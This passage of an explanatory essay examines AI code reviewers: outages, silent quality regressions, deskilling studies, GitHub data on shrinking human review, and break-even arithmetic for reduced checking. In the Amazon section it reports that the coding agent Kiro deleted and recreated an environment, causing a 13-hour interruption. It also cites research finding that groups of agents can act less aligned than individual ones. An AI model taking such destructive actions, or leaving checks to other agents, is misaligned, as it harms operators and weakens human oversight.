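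If the AI's misses are rare and scattered at random, every change carries the same small risk, so engineers can't pick out the ones most worth checking. Reading any one change may not be worth an engineer's time, even if the company would pay to have them all read.

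## What happens when the tool fails

Once engineers read fewer changes themselves, more depends on the AI reviewer working. Users notice a loud failure, such as an outage, at once because an error message appears on the pull request where the review should be. A silent failure looks like normal operation. The reviewer misses the endless retries, or gradually gets worse at finding bugs, and the pull request shows the same clean review that sound code would get.

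The volume of complaints about an AI tool is a fair guide to how often it goes down but a poor one to how often it is wrong, because people complain about what they notice. An outage affects everyone at once, and some users can do little work until it ends, so they have time to post about it. A bug the tool missed may not surface for weeks, and then it looks like a mistake by whoever wrote the code.

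### Outages and the reactions to them

Anthropic's services went down completely on 10 September 2025. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* (2025), Anthropic announced the outage at 12:28 pm Eastern time and a fix at 12:55. For about half an hour, developers couldn't use the Claude chatbot, the coding agent Claude Code, or the API that connects other companies' software to the models.

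Some of them joked about it on the forum Hacker News. One said everyone would have to go back to blindly copying code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Another recalled a joke from an earlier outage, about having to write all their code "like a caveman from December 2024".

Claude failed again on 24 February 2026, and users sent more than 4,700 reports to monitoring sites at the peak. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* collects reactions from people who compared Claude to electricity and said they couldn't work without it, and from others who reported delays. One person told the rest that AI outages happen and they should adapt.

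The errors on 25 March 2026 lasted longer. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), an entry in Anthropic's public log, records an investigation starting at 15:04 UTC and a fix at 15:37. Anthropic was investigating again at 16:58, and at 19:53 it wrote that the errors had returned.

Outages have continued since then. On 22 September, Anthropic's *Claude Status* page reported errors on three models from 00:57 UTC, and two had recovered by 01:35. IsAIDownNow, a site that tracks AI outages, recorded 78 minutes of trouble across Claude models in *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Four days later, errors on Fable 5.2 lasted 16 minutes, according to the site's *Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026* (2026). The latest incident, in its *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026), was a 74-minute delay in crediting purchases. The models still worked, but some customers who had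 just paid couldn't use them.

Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of daily problem reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the US total for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot rose from six such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

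Some of that increase must come from Claude's growing popularity. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, so if Ookla's median covers the whole period, growth in users alone would push many later days over the threshold. ChatGPT's median number of daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even as OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, so AI services haven't all become less dependable. But a team that built its routine around Claude had plenty of interruptions in early 2026.

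We know much less about what developers did during the outages. Nobody seems to have counted how many switched to another provider, turned to other work or waited. The posts include people who said they couldn't proceed, and a Slashdot commenter who always keeps several AI tools available. But people whose work had stopped had more reason and time to post than people who carried on. A few Slashdot commenters said they never used AI for coding or hadn't noticed the outage, though they were also self-selected.

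The most widely repeated figure from the February outage came from Yuchen Jin, a startup founder, who wrote that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%. NDTV reported that he was joking, and he gave no data. Even if everybody stopped working during a half-hour outage, they would lose only about 6% of an eight-hour day, unless they took a long time to get going again. Jin also wrote that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months, which is only one person's account but is better evidence of dependence than the 90% figure.

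### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

To measure the effect of losing an AI tool, researchers need many people to lose it at once while similar people keep it. This happened in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for four weeks from the end of March. Three papers compare public GitHub activity in Italy with activity in nearby countries over the same period. The comparison removes changes common to all the countries, such as any drop before Easter.

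The research concerns a chatbot that developers had been using for about four months, long before coding agents were common. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first results within weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then covered a much longer period.

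| Study | GitHub users | Comparison countries | Period | Main result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | About a week on each side of the ban's start | Releases down about 50% for two business days, among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days on each side | No significant change in overall output; less experienced users produced more |
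| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output down 6.4%; novices' output down 15.2% |

The 50% drop is small in absolute terms because releases are rare. A release is a packaged version of a program for other people to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect. Searches for virtual private networks, which can get round a national block, rose in Italy at the same time. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought output probably fell because people spent time evading the ban.

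Their second paper found that losing ChatGPT helped less experienced developers. Users with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Experienced users' overall output didn't change significantly, but they became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and requests for changes.

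Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that early ChatGPT slowed novices down by giving them faulty code that they couldn't recognise or repair. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. On this account, experienced developers could spot the bad answers and still use the tool for routine jobs. Kreitmeir and Raschky also allow that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

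By contrast, Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output fell by 15.2% during the ban and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it ended. They defined novices as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and measured output by counting new projects, code contributions and pull requests. They think novices relied heavily on ChatGPT and lacked the expertise to keep up their pace without it. More experienced users showed no significant change in output.

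Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their longer study period, arguing that four days is too short to capture the cycles of software work. This explanation is weak because they found a drop of about 8% across all users in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change. The papers also used different comparison countries and definitions of a novice. Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything on a given day but report similar results using counts.

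The studies even disagree about which tools Italians could switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates for both that fall after the study period. GitHub Copilot remained available, but output fell by a similar amount in programming languages it supported and ones it didn't, so developers probably didn't switch to it in large numbers.

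The evidence on novices is therefore evenly split. Both of the larger studies found that experienced developers kept up their overall output, as one would expect of people who had programmed for years without ChatGPT and used it for only a few months. That result provides little evidence about developers who have since handed most of their coding to agents.

### The loss of one model in 2026

A more recent natural experiment began on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5.

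The developers adapted within a day. Fable 5 was listed on 82.3% of their AI-assisted pull requests while they had it and on 0.9% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 was listed on 74.6%. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3 points). Across all their work, developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

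These developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, hardly long enough to arrange their work around it. They also had a close substitute in the same tool. The study therefore suggests that losing one good model does little harm when another is available, but it can't show what happens when a developer loses every model at once. Merging also isn't a strict test of quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account.

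No study appears to have measured developers' output during the outages of 2025 and 2026. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study how the chatbot affected students' grades, measuring how many seconds of each outage overlapped with a student's work on a question. A similar study could match the timestamps on pull requests to the providers' outage logs and check whether changes merged during an outage later needed more repairs.

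### Whether people can still do the work unaided

A developer can be stuck during an outage because they have forgotten how to do the work or because they never learned. Those who have forgotten may recover the skill with practice, but a longer outage won't much help those who never learned unless somebody teaches them.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to go four working days without them and keep a diary. Six were students and one was a junior developer. The participants put tasks off, dropped them or accepted lower standards, and often underestimated how long the work would take by hand. Some adjusted their schedules or worked overtime. Some also found advantages, such as understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own.

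The junior developer described themself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed their habit of copying code to and from a chatbot without understanding it. An undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would have skipped the study if she had had one due, much like the METR participants who held back tasks. She also had little desire to learn. The undergraduate clearly never acquired the skill, but the developer may have either lost it or never had it.

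All ten participants said that AI had got in the way of building skills, but nobody tested their skills. The researchers had also chosen people who scored high on a questionnaire about dependence. Oh and colleagues warn against treating the difficulties as evidence of lost skill, because people who have organised their work around instant help will struggle without it even if they are as skilled as before.

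Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, which is similar to a reviewer's work.

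The trial was small, and it measured what people remembered minutes after they first used a library. Participants had a chat assistant, so an agent that writes all the code could have a larger effect. How they used the assistant also mattered, and some who asked it to explain the concepts did well on the quiz. No one lost a skill, because the library was new to all of them. But the trial shows how a developer can finish a job with AI and be less able to check similar code afterwards.

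Italy's ChatGPT ban offers some evidence on the other side. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although the result was only borderline significant. Both findings could be right, because AI may well help people start using a language sooner, but people can use a language without understanding it well enough to find a bug.

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.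 This was a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the skill. Their task also resembles code review, since both involve searching through mostly normal material for something small and easily missed. But the study was observational and compared different patients before and after, so changes in who came for an examination or how busy the doctors were could explain some of the drop. It also covered only about three months before and three months after. The doctors may have kept their skill but got into the habit of waiting for the machine to mark something, in which case they might recover quickly once they knew it was permanently gone.

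Nobody has run an equivalent test on experienced code reviewers. People who rarely read code closely any more will probably lose some fluency, just as programmers get rusty in a language they stop using. A user in NDTV's article felt they were forgetting how to code while getting better at planning and design. That may be a good trade for most of the day's work, but planning and design skills won't help an engineer find the missing limit on retries if the AI reviewer overlooks it.

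### When quality drops and nothing breaks

When Claude went down on 10 September 2025, Anthropic was already dealing with a failure that had caused no outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The earliest fault began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

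Another bug ran from 25 August to 2 September and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made models drop the most likely word when choosing the next one. Anthropic had unknowingly masked this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and exposed it by removing the workaround in late August. It undid the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

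Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could look at. In its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

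The same thing happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding agent:

| Change | In effect | How it made Claude Code worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking before answering, in return for speed |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The agent forgot why it had done things and repeated itself |
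| Instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort and announced the change inside the product, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The other two changes harmed quality by accident. Errors hit Opus 4.6 on 25 March and appeared in Anthropic's log the same afternoon. By then, the lower effort setting had been in place for three weeks. The forgetting bug began on 26 March and lasted 15 days.

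Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms inside the company, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew where to look. Still, it is a documented case in which human and AI review missed the same fault at a company that builds AI reviewers, and many other companies' coding tools got worse as a result.

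Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported users' angry complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses.

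Silent failures can draw complaints early on, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal feedback, and they didn't point to any single cause. They also came from people who were watching an agent work, and who would be annoyed within minutes if it forgot its own plan.

### Why a worse reviewer is more dangerous than a missing one

An AI reviewer can easily become less annoying as it gets worse, because it raises fewer warnings when it misses more bugs. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches 60 of them and raises 45 false alarms. If it catches only 30 and raises the same number of false alarms, developers see 75 warnings instead of 105, and the share of changes that pass without a warning rises from 89.5% to 92.5%. A team that submits 50 changes a day would get about four warnings a day instead of five. Anyone who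 noticed the drop would probably conclude that the code was improving.

The remaining warnings would be right less often, which might alert engineers to the problem. But if false alarms also fell, as they do when a company raises the tool's threshold for commenting, the warnings could seem as accurate as before.

Common measures of output might not reveal the problem either. Hua found no significant change in how often developers' pull requests were merged when they moved between models whose scores on a coding benchmark differed by about 11 percentage points. The share of pull requests that failed automated checks also didn't change significantly after model upgrades. A team's tools could therefore lose that much capability without a noticeable change in these measures.

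For any single change, an outage is the bigger risk. A change that gets no AI review has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug, compared with 7.6% after a clean review from the weakened tool. The outage is less dangerous overall because it is usually short and everybody knows about it. If the reviewer is down for a day and the team merges 50 changes anyway, about three extra bugs get through. If recall stays at 30% for 20 working days, about 30 extra bugs get through, as many as in ten days of downtime.

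People can also respond to an outage by holding back risky changes or reading the code themselves. If they catch only 40% of the serious bugs this way, 6% of changes are merged with a serious bug, compared with 7% when they leave the checking to the weakened reviewer. During a silent failure, nobody has a reason to read more closely, and the studies of complacency suggest that a long run of clean reviews may lead people to read less.

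This advantage disappears if the team's software treats a missing review as a clean one. When the reviewer crashes, no comments appear and the change goes through as if it had passed, so the team doesn't notice a failure that is obvious to the provider. The advantage can also disappear under deadline pressure, when people know that the reviewer is down and merge unread code anyway.

Repairing the damage is also easier after an outage than after a silent failure. After an outage, the team knows which changes went in without a review and can run the reviewer on them once the tool is working again. After a silent failure, the team first has to find out that the tool failed and when the failure began. Anthropic eventually gave Claude Code users exact dates, but only after weeks of complaints, even though users could see the agent's mistakes.

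## How much people still review once AI review is in place

An AI reviewer's outage or silent failure does much less harm if people still read the code. The companies that sell AI reviewers present them as an addition to human review, but their customers may treat them as a replacement. Public GitHub records give partial evidence of how much people still review, because they show who commented on each pull request.

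### What GitHub's records show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, so about 84% had no sign that a person had looked at the code.

That figure reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. In the projects that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

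A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything. Conversely, someone who writes "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as a reviewer even if they read nothing.

People took part in reviews of agent-written and human-written pull requests equally often, but they wrote less about the agents' code. About 26% of their comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to AI tools, such as telling one to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Apart from these instructions and messages to other automated systems, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. The study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents may have had easier tasks.

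In the same projects, AI agents were the only reviewers on about 35% of the human-written pull requests. Some of these would have had no review at all without the AI, and the records can't show how many, so 35% can't be taken as the share on which AI replaced a human reviewer.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which had stayed steady at about 14%.

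The overall share of agents' work accepted without review may have fallen because developers became more careful over time, or because more careful projects started using agents later. In the second case, the share would have fallen even if no project had changed its habits.

The 12% and 84% figures are less contradictory than they look. Duma and colleagues used a dataset from 2025, when more agent-written changes were going in unreviewed, and they didn't limit it to merged changes. Agarwal and colleagues also count a review as human if the only person involved is the pull request's author. For agent-written changes, that author is usually the developer who gave the agent the task.

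| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures are averages across projects for the whole period, so the share with no human review is higher than the 12% at the end. Someone other than the author helped review about 25% of all merged agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones.

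If the agent counts as the author, though, the developer who gave it the task is an independent reviewer. On that reading, about 65% of agent-written changes had a human reviewer other than the author, compared with 48% of human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. For catching bugs, the developer is probably somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they can spot a mistake in it, but if they forgot to ask for a limit on retries, they may well not notice that it is missing.

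Some projects also choose which of the agents' changes to review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactoring changes (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type.

Agarwal and colleagues think projects are judging which changes are risky. If so, tests are an odd place to save review effort, because a faulty test that nobody reads can let the same bug through for years.

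More changes may be getting a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. Half of the agent-written pull requests drew no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. In early 2026 the typical agent-written change merged within two to three hours, while a human-written one took about eight. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

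### One company before and after

Unlike the GitHub studies, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) compares the same teams before and after they got an AI reviewer. It covers 4,335 pull requests in three projects at Beko, a home appliance company whose tool used GPT-4. The tool had reviewed 1,568 of them. The average number of human comments per pull request went from 0.31 to 0.28, which wasn't a statistically significant drop.

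| | Human comments before | Human comments after | Time to close before | Time to close after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |

Human comments stayed flat on average, but they doubled in Project 1 and fell by nearly 80% in Project 2, where pull requests also closed in about half the time. We would expect both changes in Project 2 if people there had started leaving the checking to the tool.

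Human reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the tool had dealt with most problems before they read the code. Suppose people reviewing alone find 50 of 100 serious bugs. If an AI reviewer catches 60 first, and people then read just as carefully and find half of the remaining 40, they find only 20. Their comments about bugs fall by 60% even though their habits haven't changed. A count of human comments is therefore a poor measure of how much people read.

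People at Beko also commented so rarely before the tool arrived that it had few human comments to replace. One developer, though, told Cihan and colleagues that reviewers might ignore problems, assuming that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

### What reviewers say

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61% said they need more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. When they can't verify part of a change in the time available, 44% said they would typically block the change if AI wrote it, and 19% if a person did.

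Reviewers also trusted tests less when the change was AI-written. The most common reason to feel ready to approve a human-written change was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%), while for AI-written changes it was that the reviewer could reason through all the critical cases themselves (55%).

In their own words, 158 respondents explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve. About 40% mentioned missing project knowledge, such as business rules or past decisions. About 30% said the code can look right but be wrong, and a similar share said there may be no accountable author to explain it.

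*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey. Since AI-written changes became common, 78% of respondents have had more pull requests to review. Many say they put off AI-written changes that are vaguely described (65%) or very large and not broken down (51%), and 13% review AI-written changes last.

Of the 200 reviewers who gave usable answers about how their review habits had changed, only 18 mentioned using AI to help with reviewing. One runs an AI model before the human review so that people can concentrate on design and architecture. But across the whole survey, reviewers ranked design lower, and running the code higher, for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. AI review doesn't seem to have freed most of these reviewers to think about design yet.

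Practitioners' public accounts are less flattering. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, with help from language models. The writers usually described agents producing code faster than people could review it, and the most common response was to review less deeply. One writer described engineers with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in one work cycle as "skimming, not reading". Some of this material is advertising by companies that sell review tools, so it is better evidence of how skimming happens than of how common it is.

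The survey answers also don't match the GitHub records well. When automated checks pass, 52% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an agent's. Yet the projects that skip some reviews merged 41% of agents' refactoring without review. The survey respondents and the developers on those projects are different people, and those who answer a long survey about code review probably care about it more than most. The survey also always asked about AI-written changes after human-written ones, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two answers.

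The survey asked about code that AI had written, not code that an AI reviewer had passed, so it can't show whether people check code less carefully after a clean AI review.

### How much people can ease off

Even if people read less, a team may end up with fewer bugs than before it had the tool. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and that people alone catch half of those bugs. Developers working unaided found about the same share of planted faults in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. The table shows how many serious bugs get past review.

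| AI reviewer | People catch half of the remaining bugs | People stop reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
| Catches 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Catches 60 | 20 | 40 |

Suppose 50 of every 100 bugs escaped review before a team adopted an AI reviewer. If the AI catches 60, people can stop reading and only 40 escape. If it catches 40 and people stop reading, 60 escape. The team is then worse off than before, even though the tool makes a change safer when people still read it as carefully as they used to.

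We can work out how much people still need to catch. Call their old catch rate h and the AI's recall r. The AI leaves a share 1 − r of the bugs. If people catch a share x of those, the share that escapes is (1 − r)(1 − x). Before the AI, it was 1 − h. The two are equal when:

x = 1 − (1 − h)/(1 − r)

If people used to catch 50% of bugs (h) and the AI catches 40% (r), people have to catch about 17% of the bugs the AI misses (x), or 10 of the remaining 60, for the team to catch as many as before. If the AI catches 60%, x is negative, so the team would catch more bugs than before even if people stopped reviewing. The same holds whenever the AI catches a larger share of bugs than people used to.

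| People's old catch rate | Break-even rate, AI catches 40% | Break-even rate, AI catches 60% | Break-even rate, AI catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 83% | 75% | 50% |

Relying on the same tool can therefore be safe for a careless team and dangerous for a careful one. A team that used to skim everything loses little if it stops reviewing. But suppose a team used to catch 90% of serious bugs, perhaps because it runs a payment system. If its AI reviewer catches 60%, people still have to catch three-quarters of the rest to match the old rate.

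The weaker AI in the example performs about as well as GPT-4 did in that experiment, while Claude Opus 5 caught about 72% of CRBugBench's public bugs. Even allowing for lower recall on private code, many ordinary teams with a current tool could probably read much less code than before without letting more bugs through per change.

Teams can do much better than break even, though. With the 60% AI, careful reading would cut escaped bugs from 50 to 20. A team that stops reading cuts them only to 40, so it saves its reviewers' time but gives up two-thirds of the possible improvement.

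### Shared blind spots, more code and outages

The break-even rate applies to the bugs that the AI missed, which may also be the hardest for people to find. Suppose the AI catches 60 of 100 bugs, and careful readers would catch 40 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Readers working alone would catch half of all the bugs. If they also caught half of the bugs that the AI missed, 20 would escape both reviews, but they catch only 10, so 30 escape.

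CRBugBench gives a rough idea of how much the bugs missed by people and AI overlap. People had caught half of its public bugs before merging and missed the other half. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. For every 100 bugs, Opus 5 therefore missed about 28, of which people had caught about 10 and missed about 18. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 14. So people and AI tend to miss some of the same bugs, but a human reader still catches a good number that the AI misses.

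Overlap also leaves people less room to ease off. With the 40% AI, they have to catch 10 of the remaining 60 bugs to break even. If they would catch 30 of them at full care, their catch rate can fall by two-thirds. If they would catch only 20, it can fall by only half.

More code has a larger effect. Suppose coding agents double the number of changes to 2,000, with 200 serious bugs. An AI reviewer that catches 60% of the bugs misses 80. If people stop reviewing the code, all 80 escape, compared with 50 before the team had any AI. To hold the total at 50, people have to catch 30 of the 80, or 37.5%.

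Reviewers may not have time to read every change as carefully as before. If they can read only half of them that carefully, they catch a quarter of the remaining bugs and miss 60. The share of changes that go in with a serious bug still falls from 5% to 3%, and the team delivers twice as much, but the engineers on call have 60 failures to deal with instead of 50.

A short outage lets only a few more serious bugs through. Suppose the team submits its original 1,000 changes over 20 working days and nobody reads them. With the AI that catches 60% of serious bugs, two escape on a normal day. If the AI is down and the team keeps merging, five escape that day. One such day raises the 20-day total from 40 to 43, and it would take four such days for the total to pass 50.

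If people still catch half of the bugs that reach them, one bug escapes on a normal day and two or three escape during an outage. They catch about 19 bugs in total over the 19 ordinary days, compared with two or three on the day of the outage. But an average may not show how bad a single day can be, because one of the five bugs introduced during an outage might break the login checks.

### OpenAI and Amazon

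OpenAI reported that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug-fix work, but its engineers may still be reading less code than they did before. In the example, escaped bugs fall from 50 to 40 even if people stop reading altogether. OpenAI didn't expect people to read everything closely. In the same post, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that the volume of code from autonomous coding systems "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight".

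In April 2026 OpenAI deliberately replaced people with AI in a related kind of check, the approval of an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that moves many approvals from the user to a separate agent. With it, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user without the setting, compared with 3 with it. The setting already accounted for most of the text processed by Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI.

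These approvals cover what an agent may do while it works, such as connecting to the internet, not whether to merge its finished code. Replacing people with AI may also have been an improvement. Trębacz and colleagues say that some users approved commands without fully understanding the consequences and others switched the approvals off. If people caught few harmful actions, an AI wouldn't have to be very good to do better. But OpenAI hasn't published how many harmful actions people stopped, so we can't make the comparison.

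Amazon may have shown in March 2026 what happens when human checking falls behind. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times on a meeting that Amazon's retail business called after a series of outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

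Amazon disputes this reading. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the company said the meeting was a regular weekly one and that only one of the incidents involved AI. It said that incident's cause was "unrelated to AI": an engineering team made a user error, and Amazon's systems let the error have a wider impact than it should have. According to CNBC, the reference to AI was gone from the document by the time of the meeting.

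In a separate incident in December 2025, a cost calculator for Amazon's cloud customers was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon called this a user error too.

An incident can be both "user error" and "AI-assisted". If an agent makes a harmful change and an engineer lets it through, both the agent's work and the human check were faulty. The systems that should have limited the damage also failed, by Amazon's own account. Orosz thinks the engineer who gave the agent too much freedom is responsible, but points out that Amazon was pushing engineers to use agents for as much work as possible.

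None of these accounts establishes whether an AI reviewer had checked the changes or how closely people had read them. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", but that is one person's impression of a very large company. The outages are weak evidence that a decline in human review caused the damage, and better evidence that Amazon's managers wanted experienced people to look at more AI-assisted changes.

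### When everyone counts on someone else

A change can pass through several checks without anyone reading it properly. The developer who gave the agent the task glances at the code and submits it, expecting the AI reviewer and a colleague to look at it. The colleague sees that the AI found nothing, assumes the developer has read the code, and approves it after a glance. The company that makes the AI reviewer has set it to leave out doubtful findings, partly because it expects people to read the code too. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less when they think others will act.

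The losses multiply when developers and their colleagues both stop checking. Suppose the agents' drafts of the 1,000 changes contain 200 serious bugs, and the developers catch half of them before submitting. The AI reviewer catches 60% of the remaining 100, colleagues catch half of what is left, and 20 escape. If only the developers or only the colleagues stop checking, 40 escape. If both stop, 80 escape. Each group might think that its own shortcut lets 20 more bugs through, but together the shortcuts let 60 more through.

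Teams of AI agents may have a similar problem. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained individually to behave well can still behave badly as a group. One possible reason is that each agent leaves the checking to the others.

If so, a company shouldn't assume that every extra AI reviewer adds its full recall. The problem could arise among agents even though they lack the personal incentives that lead engineers to stop checking, such as protecting their careers or getting home in the evening.

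The evidence for diffusion of responsibility among human code reviewers is also indirect. Agarwal and colleagues quote one writer as saying, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". But 29% of reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said unclear ownership would make them stop and ask for more information about an AI-written change, twice the share who said so about human-written changes. People who notice that nobody is responsible may well become more careful. However, they have no reason to stop when a change has a named developer, a clean AI review and a colleague's approval, even if neither the developer nor the colleague has read it.

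## How to keep the safeguard working

Some remedies apply when the AI reviewer is obviously down. Others check whether any reviewer, human or AI, is still catching bugs when everything looks normal.

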